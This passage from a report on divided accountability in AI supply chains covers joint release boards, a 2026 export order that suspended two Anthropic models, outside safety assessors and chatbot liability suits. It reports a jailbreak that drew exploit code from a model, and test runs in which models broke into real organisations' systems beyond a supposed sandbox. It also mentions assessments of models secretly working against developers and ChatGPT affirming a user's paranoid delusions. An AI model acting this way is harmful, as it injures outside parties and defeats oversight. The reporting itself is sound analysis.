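The companies had agreed to decide together, but each could still launch its own products alone. OpenAI controlled ChatGPT as completely as Microsoft controlled Bing, and if Murati's testimony concerned the joint board, OpenAI could skip a review as easily as Microsoft could. "Unequal control" therefore does not fully describe the problem, because an equal partnership with the same arrangement would have had the same gap.

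As a technical remedy, the companies could encrypt a new model's weights so that no service for outside users can start until both have supplied a key. A partner that wanted to go ahead alone would then have to break into the system, which is much harder to excuse than missing a meeting. However, one company could use its key to delay a competitor's product for commercial reasons. A deadline for decisions and an outside arbitrator would limit that danger.

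An outside regulator could also enforce the rule. In its 2023 account, Microsoft supported a licensing system in which a regulator would oversee the most capable models. A regulator does not depend on OpenAI's goodwill or Microsoft's money, so it could punish either company. But it would need to know about a test before it reached users, and even some of OpenAI's own directors seem to have learned of this test by chance.

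A single case cannot show how often joint boards fail. The board may have prevented other releases that the public never heard about, and it refused or delayed two enhancements to GPT-4, which suggests that it had some effect. It is also unclear whether the board would have approved the India test if Microsoft had asked. But the case does show that a joint approval rule is not enough on its own. Microsoft gave the public access to the model without permission, even though the two companies had a written procedure, a shared interest in the model's success and more than a year to prepare.

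## Three cases from 2026: a withdrawn model, misconfigured tests and a military contract

Microsoft and OpenAI had a written rule for approving releases, and Microsoft broke it. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models away from foreigners. Anthropic and its cloud partners had no working procedure for this, and no firm in the chain was set up to tell who was a foreigner.

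### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic was responsible for the safeguards, including the classifiers that block hacking requests. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that the US government, AISI and private testers helped it attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch.

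Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to both models, even those who were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Export law can treat releasing technology to a foreign national within the country as an export. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

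Firms further down the chain knew more about the users, though not enough. A cloud company sees the country of a billing account, but an account billed in Ohio may serve a French doctor. In the clinical example, the hospital probably knows most, because US employers have to check that their staff may work in the country. To use that knowledge, the hospital would have had to mark each doctor's login, and the software firm and the cloud company would have had to pass the mark to the laboratory with every request. They could not have built this in one Friday evening. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig now advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need such controls.

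Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft lost access to the models along with everyone else. The order was addressed to Anthropic, and the hosts do not seem to have had a say in how Anthropic complied.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government issued the order after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Testing a developer's safeguards is a useful thing for a host to do. But the government apparently learned of the result before the two firms had agreed on how serious it was, since on the day of the order Anthropic could only say which report it believed had prompted the order.

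Anthropic thought the finding was minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 removed little danger, because an attacker could have used a model that was still on sale. Anthropic was testing its own product, but it named the other models, so outsiders can repeat the comparison. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so the government's position is much harder to assess.

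Nobody accepted fault. Anthropic apologised to customers for the disruption but called the order a misunderstanding. It warned that applying the same standard elsewhere would stop nearly all new frontier releases. It also repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

Access returned in stages, beginning on 26 June, when the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, which Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes as the end of an 18-day standoff. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day and promised to re-enable it on the three clouds "as quickly as possible". A software firm that bought access through one of those clouds could therefore expect to wait longer than one that bought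 it directly from Anthropic.

The model also came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, and passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. An integrator that had tested its product before the withdrawal had good reason to test it again. Few firms can have been in that position, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, but the same order a year after launch would do far more damage.

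Anthropic then began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. According to Anthropic, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first criterion. A shared score would help a host and a developer agree on how urgent a jailbreak is. The outline covers how developers should respond, but not when a host that finds a jailbreak should go to the government.

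Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce, which seems fair, since nothing in it prevents another such order. Such an order also works only while the developer keeps the model's weights private. A few weeks later, as Laufer notes in Fast Company, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the full weights of its Kimi K3 model, which no government can now withdraw.

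### Tests that reached real companies

Developers often hire specialists to test whether a model can break into computer systems. Several have used Irregular, a company based in Tel Aviv. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests with Irregular.

BTW Media describes the tests as open-ended "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the player must break into a practice system and find something hidden there. The models' instructions described a simulated environment with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the public internet, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic found the breaches only when it reviewed more than 141,000 past test runs, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar event.

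Meta also disclosed a case, and on 4 August OpenAI reported a case separate from its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to ComplexDiscovery, Irregular operated the test environments in all three companies' cases.

The companies describe the cause differently. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between itself and a testing partner. That explanation leaves some of the responsibility with each. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that the laboratories pointed to a "misconfiguration" involving Irregular. Irregular replied that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that it had no "current open issues".

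A sandbox is a closed environment for running software safely. Irregular's reply is probably correct, but it does little to clear Irregular of blame. If the models did not break out, someone had left the environment open, and Irregular was operating it.

Irregular was therefore in the best position to disconnect the machines, but Anthropic could have checked that they were disconnected. It was supplying models that could break into real companies, and it evidently had access to records of the runs, since it later reviewed them. A simple check is to have the machine try to reach an outside website before each run, and not start the test if it succeeds. A contract could require the contractor to isolate the machines and require the developer to see the result of that check before handing over the model.

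The two companies have not published their contract, which may already have assigned the task. "Misunderstanding" could mean that each company thought the other had dealt with the connection, or that one believed the test was supposed to have internet access. The second resembles AISI's accident in July, when the testers had deliberately switched on access.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

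On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations whose staff will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The agreements settled many more of the terms of outside testing in advance.

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether the safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it may interview |
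| METR | Look for undesirable behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | One run; narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

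Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one set of terms. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, provides the devices and pays for the computing, but does not pay Transluce. Transluce can ask for more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI and then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly.

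Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information. The committee receives the complete version. This improves on the joint board with Microsoft, whose decisions did not always reach OpenAI's directors.

Apollo's publication rules are stricter in one respect. According to extracts quoted by the blogger thezvi, Apollo may publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

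Critics compare these terms with Altman's promise in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI controls much of what the assessors can examine and gave each of them different terms. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

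The critics are right that this falls short of the promise. The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models is a particular weakness, because unreleased models can evidently harm outsiders. One of the Anthropic models that broke into real systems was an internal research model.

The agreements also cover different work from Irregular's. Apollo, METR and Transluce will mostly examine models, records and existing tests, so they are less likely to need a practice network that somebody has to disconnect. If a test needs isolation, the on-site arrangement makes OpenAI the obvious firm to provide it. OpenAI could still fail to isolate the test, given that its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Transluce's work starts in December, so it is too early to know whether the procedure for disputes will work when an assessor finds something embarrassing.

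### Who decides how the military uses Claude

Claude reached American defence users through a chain much like the one in the clinical example. Anthropic trained the model, Amazon ran it on its cloud, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, offered it within its software to intelligence and defence agencies. In July 2025, Anthropic also signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

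The two sides then failed to agree on how the department could use the model. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the model would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes. They thus disagreed about whether Anthropic could rule out uses that the law allowed.

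Each could make a reasonable argument. A developer knows more than its customers about how its model fails, which matters a great deal if a weapon acts on the model's output without a person checking it. The department knows the operation, and courts and elected officials can hold it accountable for the use of force in a way they cannot hold a software supplier.

The department also feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during active operations. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence from the government. Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and Anthropic had complained that a possible military operation would break its terms of use.

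On 3 March 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws and barred its products from the department's contracts. Anthropic challenged both decisions. On 27 August, a federal court in California ruled against the department on the first law, which deals with the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a security system, and issued a permanent injunction. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the decision under the second law, FASCSA.

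Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers risks from "any person", so the department did not have to show hostile intent. The two courts also drew different conclusions about the motive from the same facts. The California court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, whereas the appeals court attributed the decision to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term.

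The appeals court's reasoning about control affects other developers too. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited the refusals at the agency, although Anthropic had since resolved them. The court thus accepted that a customer could treat the refusals a developer trains into its model as a security risk.

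Anthropic has challenged the ruling, but the FASCSA order still applied in mid-November. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the order as an active requirement and to look for both direct and indirect uses of Anthropic's technology. Mondaq adds that a contractor does not have to remove Claude, or certify that it does not use it, until a contracting officer directs it to in writing.

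This could easily affect an integrator that took no part in the dispute. If the software firm in the clinical example sold its summariser to a military hospital, it might have to certify that the product did not use Claude. A firm that buys a finished assistant built on several models may not be able to tell whether Claude is one of them.

### Comparing the cases

In all three cases, one party needed something that only another could provide. Anthropic had to exclude foreign users but depended on others to identify them. It also needed closed test machines, which Irregular ran. The Defense Department needed a model that would not refuse during an operation, and Anthropic had trained the model to refuse.

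A clearer contract would have helped much more in some of these cases than in others. It would probably have helped most in Irregular's tests, because nobody wanted the models on the internet and checking that they were offline takes almost no effort. For the export order, a contract could at most have set up a way to pass on users' nationality, which few firms would have paid for before June. In the military case, the parties understood each other's terms well enough but disagreed about them, so more precise wording might only have made the break happen sooner.

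The customer's power also mattered. Müller's firm could ask Microsoft to relax a filter and had to accept the answer, while the Defense Department could exclude its supplier and tell other companies to do the same. A usage limit in a developer's terms is therefore weaker against a government than against a small business, even if the wording is the same.

These three cases don't show how often joint deployments fail. They are well known because something went wrong, and nobody has counted the deployments in which a similar arrangement worked. Three failures would be a rate of 10% among 30 deployments, but 0.01% among 30,000.

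Anthropic's review comes closest to giving a total, but three organisations in 141,000 runs is not a failure rate either. Many of those runs may have had no internet connection and so could not have reached a real company. Several runs may have entered the same organisation, or one run may have entered several. The relevant figure would be the share of runs with an open connection in which a model attacked a real system.

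Companies also find more failures when they look for them. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed an incident. A developer that never searched would appear to have had fewer failures. Examining only the failures that companies found also makes it risky to infer causes from these cases. Unclear duties between firms may be just as common in deployments that went well. To find out, a researcher would have to compare failures with a sample of ordinary deployments chosen before their outcomes were known.

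## Lawsuits that name more than one firm

After Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems during tests, Anthropic and its contractor gave separate accounts of the cause, and nobody had to decide between them. If an injured person sues two firms, a jury may have to decide between their accounts and assign each firm a percentage of the blame. No jury has done this in the best-known chatbot cases against a developer and its partner.

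### How courts divide a loss

In a hypothetical case, the clinical-note summariser injures a patient, who wins $3 million, including $1 million for medical care and lost wages and $2 million for pain and suffering. The jury puts 60% of the blame on the software firm, 30% on the laboratory and 10% on the cloud company. The software firm is bankrupt and has no insurance.

How much the patient receives depends on the state and the type of claim. Under full joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full award from either solvent firm. California courts apply this rule to firms that helped supply the same defective product. For ordinary negligence, California makes each firm liable for all the financial loss but only for its own share of the pain and suffering. Florida has largely abolished joint liability, so each firm pays only its own share.

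| Rule | Patient collects | Most the laboratory can owe the patient |
|---|---|---|
| California, one defective product | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
| California, negligence | $1.8 million | $1.6 million |
| Florida | $1.2 million | $0.9 million |

This is one reason lawyers argue about whether a chatbot is legally a "product". If it is, the patient does not have to prove carelessness, and in California a partner in the supply chain may also have to pay a bankrupt firm's share of the damages.

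Reed and colleagues, writing about regulation, object to putting the full burden on one party, because that party then answers for matters outside its knowledge and control. The objection is fair from the laboratory's point of view, but someone has to bear the bankrupt firm's share, and the patient had even less control than the laboratory.

A firm that pays more than its share can claim the excess from the others through a claim called contribution. In California, the solvent firms split a bankrupt firm's share in proportion to their own blame. If the laboratory pays the full $3 million, it can recover $750,000 from the cloud company, which then bears 25% of the loss although it was only 10% to blame.

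The cloud company can avoid this by settling early. If a California judge finds that the company settled in good faith, the other defendants cannot claim contribution from it, and the amount they owe falls only by what it paid. A settlement of $200,000 would leave the laboratory facing $2.8 million. Partners with a small role therefore have good reason to settle before a jury divides the blame.

An indemnity between the firms changes none of this for the patient, who never agreed to give up a claim against any of them.

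### When a component's maker is liable

In cases about components, American courts often follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law*, a summary of legal rules. Under its 1998 volume on product liability, the maker of a component that is not defective can still be liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product, the integration made the product defective, and the defect caused the harm.

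A laboratory that sells every customer the same access to its model would normally be liable only for defects in the model itself. If it sends engineers to help the software firm choose its training data and write the system prompt, it could also be liable for defects in the summariser, even though that help may well make the summariser safer.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's lawsuit tested these rules on a language model. Her 14-year-old son died by suicide in Florida in February 2024, after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app made by Character Technologies. That October, she sued the company, its two founders and Google in federal court.

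Google did not sell the Character.AI app. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on conversational models at Google and left in 2021 to start the company. Google later supplied the company with cloud computing, and in August 2024 it licensed the company's technology and rehired both men. Garcia alleged that the model behind the app originated at Google. Google replied that the two companies were entirely separate and that it had not designed or managed the app or any component of it.

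On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, including claims against Google. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could make the defendant liable.

Judge Conway accepted that Google could be liable as the maker of a component, because Garcia had alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the company's wrongdoing, which requires a firm to know about the wrongdoing and give substantial help. Garcia alleged that Google knew from internal warnings about the technology, and that its help included the cloud services.

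The second claim, aiding and abetting, is more worrying for hosts because they can be liable without having designed anything. Most hosts know too little about a customer's product for such a claim to succeed. Google was unusual because, according to Garcia, its staff had studied the dangers of this kind of model, and that safety work became evidence against the company.

The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open after the ruling, which is reasonable because the judge was assessing only the complaint and other courts do not have to follow her.

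In January 2026, Garcia, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. Under Florida's rule, a jury that found both companies liable would normally have assigned each a percentage of the fault. Because of the settlement, no jury decided what share, if any, belonged to Google.

### The Adams estate's claim against Microsoft

First County Bank, the executor of Suzanne Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft in San Francisco in December 2025, as Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025) reports. Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. She was 83. Soelberg had talked to ChatGPT for months about his fear that people were watching him and trying to kill him, and in videos he posted, ChatGPT agreed with him.

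The estate alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety testing of GPT-4o to a single week to launch one day before Google. The estate also accuses Microsoft of approving the release "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated", according to Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*. They describe the case as the first wrongful death suit over a chatbot to target Microsoft.

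The public evidence supports some parts of this accusation better than others. Microsoft took part in safety work on GPT-4o. OpenAI's system card for the model thanks Microsoft's Bing and safety teams "for their partnership on safe deployment" (Insurance Journal, 2025). It is also plausible that Microsoft approved the release, given the companies' joint safety board.

It is much less clear whether Microsoft knew the testing had been cut short. OpenAI published the system card in August 2024, three months after the launch, and its acknowledgments do not show what Microsoft knew in May. The joint board's minutes might, if it kept any. The estate can ask for them during discovery, when each side has to hand over relevant documents.

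The estate also has to prove that the approval contributed to the killing. Collins and colleagues report that the public chats contain no specific conversation about Soelberg killing his mother or himself, and that the estate says OpenAI has declined to provide the full history.

The model had also changed by then. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, filed in another case, lists updates to GPT-4o in November 2024, January 2025 and that spring, including one that OpenAI withdrew because the model had become too agreeable. If an update caused the problem, Microsoft could argue that it had approved a different version. The estate would answer that OpenAI had already loosened the safeguards at launch. If the joint board reviewed only the first release, neither argument would do much to protect users of later versions.

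### Other suits and where they stand

In March 2026, Rita Chesterton, a Pennsylvania woman, also sued OpenAI and Microsoft. She alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her delusions and contributed to a psychotic episode. *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (Redmond, 2026) describes Microsoft as OpenAI's parent company, but Microsoft owns only about 27% of the business. Owning shares in a company does not normally make a shareholder liable for its products, so Chesterton needs to show that Microsoft itself did something wrong. Her lawyers accuse both companies of rushing ChatGPT to market without adequate safeguards.

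Other plaintiffs have left Microsoft out. Tech Justice Law's complaint, which concerns the suicide of a 24-year-old woman in Montreal, describes Microsoft as the exclusive cloud provider whose machines OpenAI used to build, train and run GPT-4o. It names only OpenAI companies and Altman as defendants, because they "played the most direct and tangible roles". The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also leaves Microsoft out. Lawyers may omit a company to keep a case manageable, so these omissions do not show that a host is safe from liability.

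Microsoft declined to comment on Chesterton's suit and made no immediate comment on the estate's. OpenAI has defended itself in other cases with arguments that Microsoft could also use. In October, it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting, arguing that chatbots are not liable for criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The first argument fits the Adams case less well because the estate complains that ChatGPT fed a delusion, not that it supplied facts. If courts accept the second argument, the estate will have to rely on negligence, and what Microsoft knew in May 2024 will matter even more.

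In February, Judge Stephen M. Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI in San Francisco and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Adams case is now among them. Coordination puts similar cases before one judge but does not decide who is right. At a hearing on 24 July, the plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The judge was still planning how to handle them, and the litigation could last for years.

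Soelberg's own estate has a separate case in federal court. OpenAI wanted the court to dismiss it because of the Adams suit, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) quotes his reason, that a model may lack safeguards against harm to others but have them against self-harm, or the reverse. It also says the two cases have the same defendants, but the law firm Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026) mentions Microsoft as a defendant only in the Adams suit.

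None of these rulings decides whether Microsoft did anything wrong.

### Whether a partner is safer if it stays out

The Adams estate blames Microsoft for its part in a safety review, and Garcia used Google's internal warnings against the company. A cautious company lawyer might conclude that a partner should never examine a model's risks.

American law partly supports this advice. A company usually has no duty to protect strangers from somebody else's product. But if it undertakes to protect them, it may have to do so with reasonable care, especially if other people rely on it. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a shopper sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* over slippery shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval, even though the publisher had neither made nor sold them.

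*Artiglio v. Corning* (1998) is closer to Microsoft's situation and more encouraging for the company. Dow Chemical had studied the safety of silicone for Dow Corning, which it half owned and which later made breast implants. California's Supreme Court held that this research gave Dow Chemical no duty to the women who received the implants, because Dow Chemical had never undertaken to ensure the implants were safe.

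A partner that only tests a model and passes on the results is in a position much like Dow Chemical's. A partner that votes on the release has a larger role, and a court could reasonably hold it responsible for voting carelessly. That would be a drawback for a joint board whose members can block a launch, although that power is also what makes the board useful.

Staying out of safety review also has risks. A partner that sells the model in its own product, as Microsoft does with Copilot, can be liable for a defect whether or not it reviewed the model, so a review mainly reduces the chance of harm. If a careful company in the same position would have tested the model, failing to test is evidence of negligence. The advice to stay out therefore makes most sense for a partner that only invests or supplies computing power.

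Legal liability can discourage a partner from reviewing a model even when the review would reduce the expected loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release has a 10% chance of causing a $100 million loss, and a partner's review would cut that chance to 4%. A court would assign the partner 20% of any loss if it reviewed the model, but only 2% if it stayed out. The review would lower the total expected loss from $10 million to $4 million, but raise the partner's expected liability from $200,000 to $800,000.

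| | Partner stays out | Partner reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10 million | $4 million |
| Partner's expected bill | $0.2 million | $0.8 million |
| Developer's expected bill | $9.8 million | $3.2 million |

The review prevents $6 million of expected harm but makes the partner $600,000 worse off. The developer saves $6.6 million, so it could easily pay the partner to do the review or promise to cover the extra liability. But if the developer expects to escape most lawsuits over the harm, it has little reason to pay for a review.

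Lawmakers could instead protect partners that review a model in good faith. Similarly, American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, partly because firms might otherwise avoid making repairs. Complete protection would let a board approve everything without consequences. A better rule would protect a partner that keeps a record of its review and acts on what it finds, but leave it liable if it ignores a serious warning.

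If courts divided a loss by each firm's knowledge and control, as Reed and colleagues propose for regulatory duties, a reviewer would bear little of the loss unless it had a veto. But a firm could still reduce its share by avoiding knowledge, unless courts also counted what it should have known.

### The EU's new rules for component makers

What a firm knew matters much less under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The damage can include medically recognised harm to mental health, so claims like Chesterton's could qualify.

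The 1985 directive already made component makers liable, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The new one expressly covers software, including AI. A component can also be a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. A laboratory is therefore unlikely to avoid liability merely because its model runs on a remote server and the software firm never receives a copy.

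If the clinical summariser injures a patient in Germany, the software firm is liable for the whole product, even if the defect came from the laboratory's model. The laboratory is also liable if a defect in its model made the summariser defective and the software firm integrated the model or agreed to its integration. The patient can then collect the full loss from either firm, and no contract between the firms can limit the patient's claim.

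The laboratory has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the summariser or from the software firm's instructions. It might argue, for example, that the software firm's fine-tuning removed refusals that had worked. The software firm would reply that the refusals were too fragile from the start, and they might need experts to settle the dispute. The patient does not have to wait for the outcome, because the software firm is liable either way.

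The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. These rules matter a great deal when the laboratory's work is hard to separate from the software firm's.

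*Law at the Speed of AI* notes that a court judging whether a product is defective considers its ability to keep learning after it is sold. Makers also remain liable for defects from updates they control. A developer in the position the plaintiffs describe for GPT-4o therefore could not avoid liability by showing that the original version was safe.

Firms can still divide the cost between themselves. A special rule lets a software firm agree in advance not to claim its losses back from a small or very small company that supplies a defective software component. A frontier laboratory would normally be too large to benefit, but a start-up that supplies a filter could.

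Under the directive, an investor that only sits on a safety board is not a manufacturer, so taking part in a review would not by itself make it liable. An injured person could still sue it for negligence under national law, which would again raise the question of whether the investor had taken on a duty.

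## Interviews with developers and counts of incidents

A contract can give a firm a safety duty that none of its engineers knows about. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) reports interviews with 27 people who build AI systems about the harms those systems might cause. The participants readily acknowledged possible harms but usually thought someone else in the supply chain should deal with them.

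### Whose job the engineers thought it was

The participants worked in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. They included four university researchers, seven contributors to open-source projects and employees of eight companies. All but one of the participants were men. Widder and Nafus found them through public email addresses, their own contacts, paid services and referrals. Most interviews lasted about an hour. Widder and Nafus published the final version in the journal *Big Data & Society* in 2023, but the interviews took place before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

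Software engineers like to build from modules, self-contained parts that others can use without knowing how they work inside. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder and Nafus explain that this approach makes large systems manageable but splits up the knowledge a person would need to judge possible harms.

A university researcher at the top of the chain had developed a general method for improving models. He said its possible uses were endless and saw no danger beyond the ways people can abuse any machine learning. Another participant compared himself to someone who sells pipe-making equipment to a customer who then uses it to make gun barrels.

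Further down the chain, an engineer had assembled translation demonstrations from existing open-source parts. He did not take full responsibility for the software framework because others had built it, and he left responsibility for any bias in the translations to the client that would offer the finished service.

A technical lead whose company made virtual-reality products for defence customers was closer to the users, but he was glad that programme managers dealt with them. He worried more about his supplier, Facebook, because he did not trust it and his products ran on its headsets. Unlike the university researcher, his company could vet each customer, but he expected vetting to become impractical as the company grew.

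Companies also had trouble assigning responsibility internally. One participant had no time at work for responsible AI. Another, who talked to customers, thought he might be better suited than an engineer to fill in the ethics assessment, but it was not his role. Some teams left model cards, which describe a model's uses and limits, to contractors.

*No One to Blame* (2026) treats gaps within an organisation and gaps between organisations as separate obstacles to accountability. A contract clause that names the software firm closes only the gap between firms. The firm's lawyers may sign a promise to retest the summariser after every update without telling the engineers who install the updates.

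Some engineers acted on harms outside their own module. One team removed tools that would have made it easy to turn a face detector into a system for identifying people. Another kept putting off a project to track garment workers until the client withdrew. Reputation, sympathy for users and awkward questions from friends made participants think about how others would use their work.

Widder and Nafus suggest that each firm could add what it knows to a model card as the model moves down the chain. Contracts could support this, and customers could routinely question their suppliers. A more radical option is to stop building general-purpose modules and develop each system with the people it will affect. They cite a health project in North Carolina that required, among other things, 19 months of weekly meetings to produce a patient intake form. A software firm might work this way with one hospital,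 but an AI laboratory with thousands of customers could not, so better model cards and contracts are more realistic for frontier models.

### Whether newer studies agree

An earlier study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), found that developers who wanted to prevent harm still left the main responsibility to users, although one who worked on healthcare AI felt directly responsible for some users' well-being.

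Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 practitioners and surveyed 86 about building software on models that others had trained. The developers knew a good deal about possible failures but often did too little about them, especially when preparing a project and choosing a model. They also had poor documentation and too little guidance from policy and regulation.

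Both studies found that developers were aware of harms but did not do enough about them. Widder and Nafus's participants often thought the work belonged to someone else, whereas the developers in the newer study more often lacked instructions, standard tests or information. A checklist helps developers who want to test a model and do not know how, but it does little for those who think testing is the laboratory's job until someone with authority assigns the task.

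Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a customer may not learn of a risk: the supplier may keep it confidential, the supplier may not know about it, or it may arise only when several firms' parts work together. Better documentation from the supplier solves only the first problem.

Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) that AI supply chains lack the modularity of conventional ones. This is compatible with Widder and Nafus's claim, because engineers can treat a model as a separate part even though, as the fine-tuning experiments showed, its behaviour changes with everything around it. Hopkins and colleagues also describe a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records let each firm plausibly blame another.

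*Measuring What Matters* (2025) offers application builders a way to test their finished products, but warns that this testing may inadvertently shift the burden of evaluation away from frontier developers. Laufer and colleagues found the same danger in their economic model.

Neither interview study singles out firms that rent a frontier model through a cloud company. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues looked at reused models in general, including those that developers download from sites such as Hugging Face, and left out safety-critical fields with strict engineering rules. A firm that rents a model sees less of it than one that downloads it. Poor documentation may therefore hurt the renting firm more, but that is an inference. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) repeats the finding that firms take responsibility only for the parts they control, but cites Widder and Nafus for this, so it is not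 independent confirmation.

Interviews also record what people say about their work, which may differ from what they do. One engineer may call testing somebody else's job but still do it before a launch, and another may describe careful checks that the team usually skips. Researchers would need test records and contracts to check these accounts. They also cannot tell how common an attitude is from interviews with 27 people, some of whom were the researchers' own contacts.

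### Three parties in a news report

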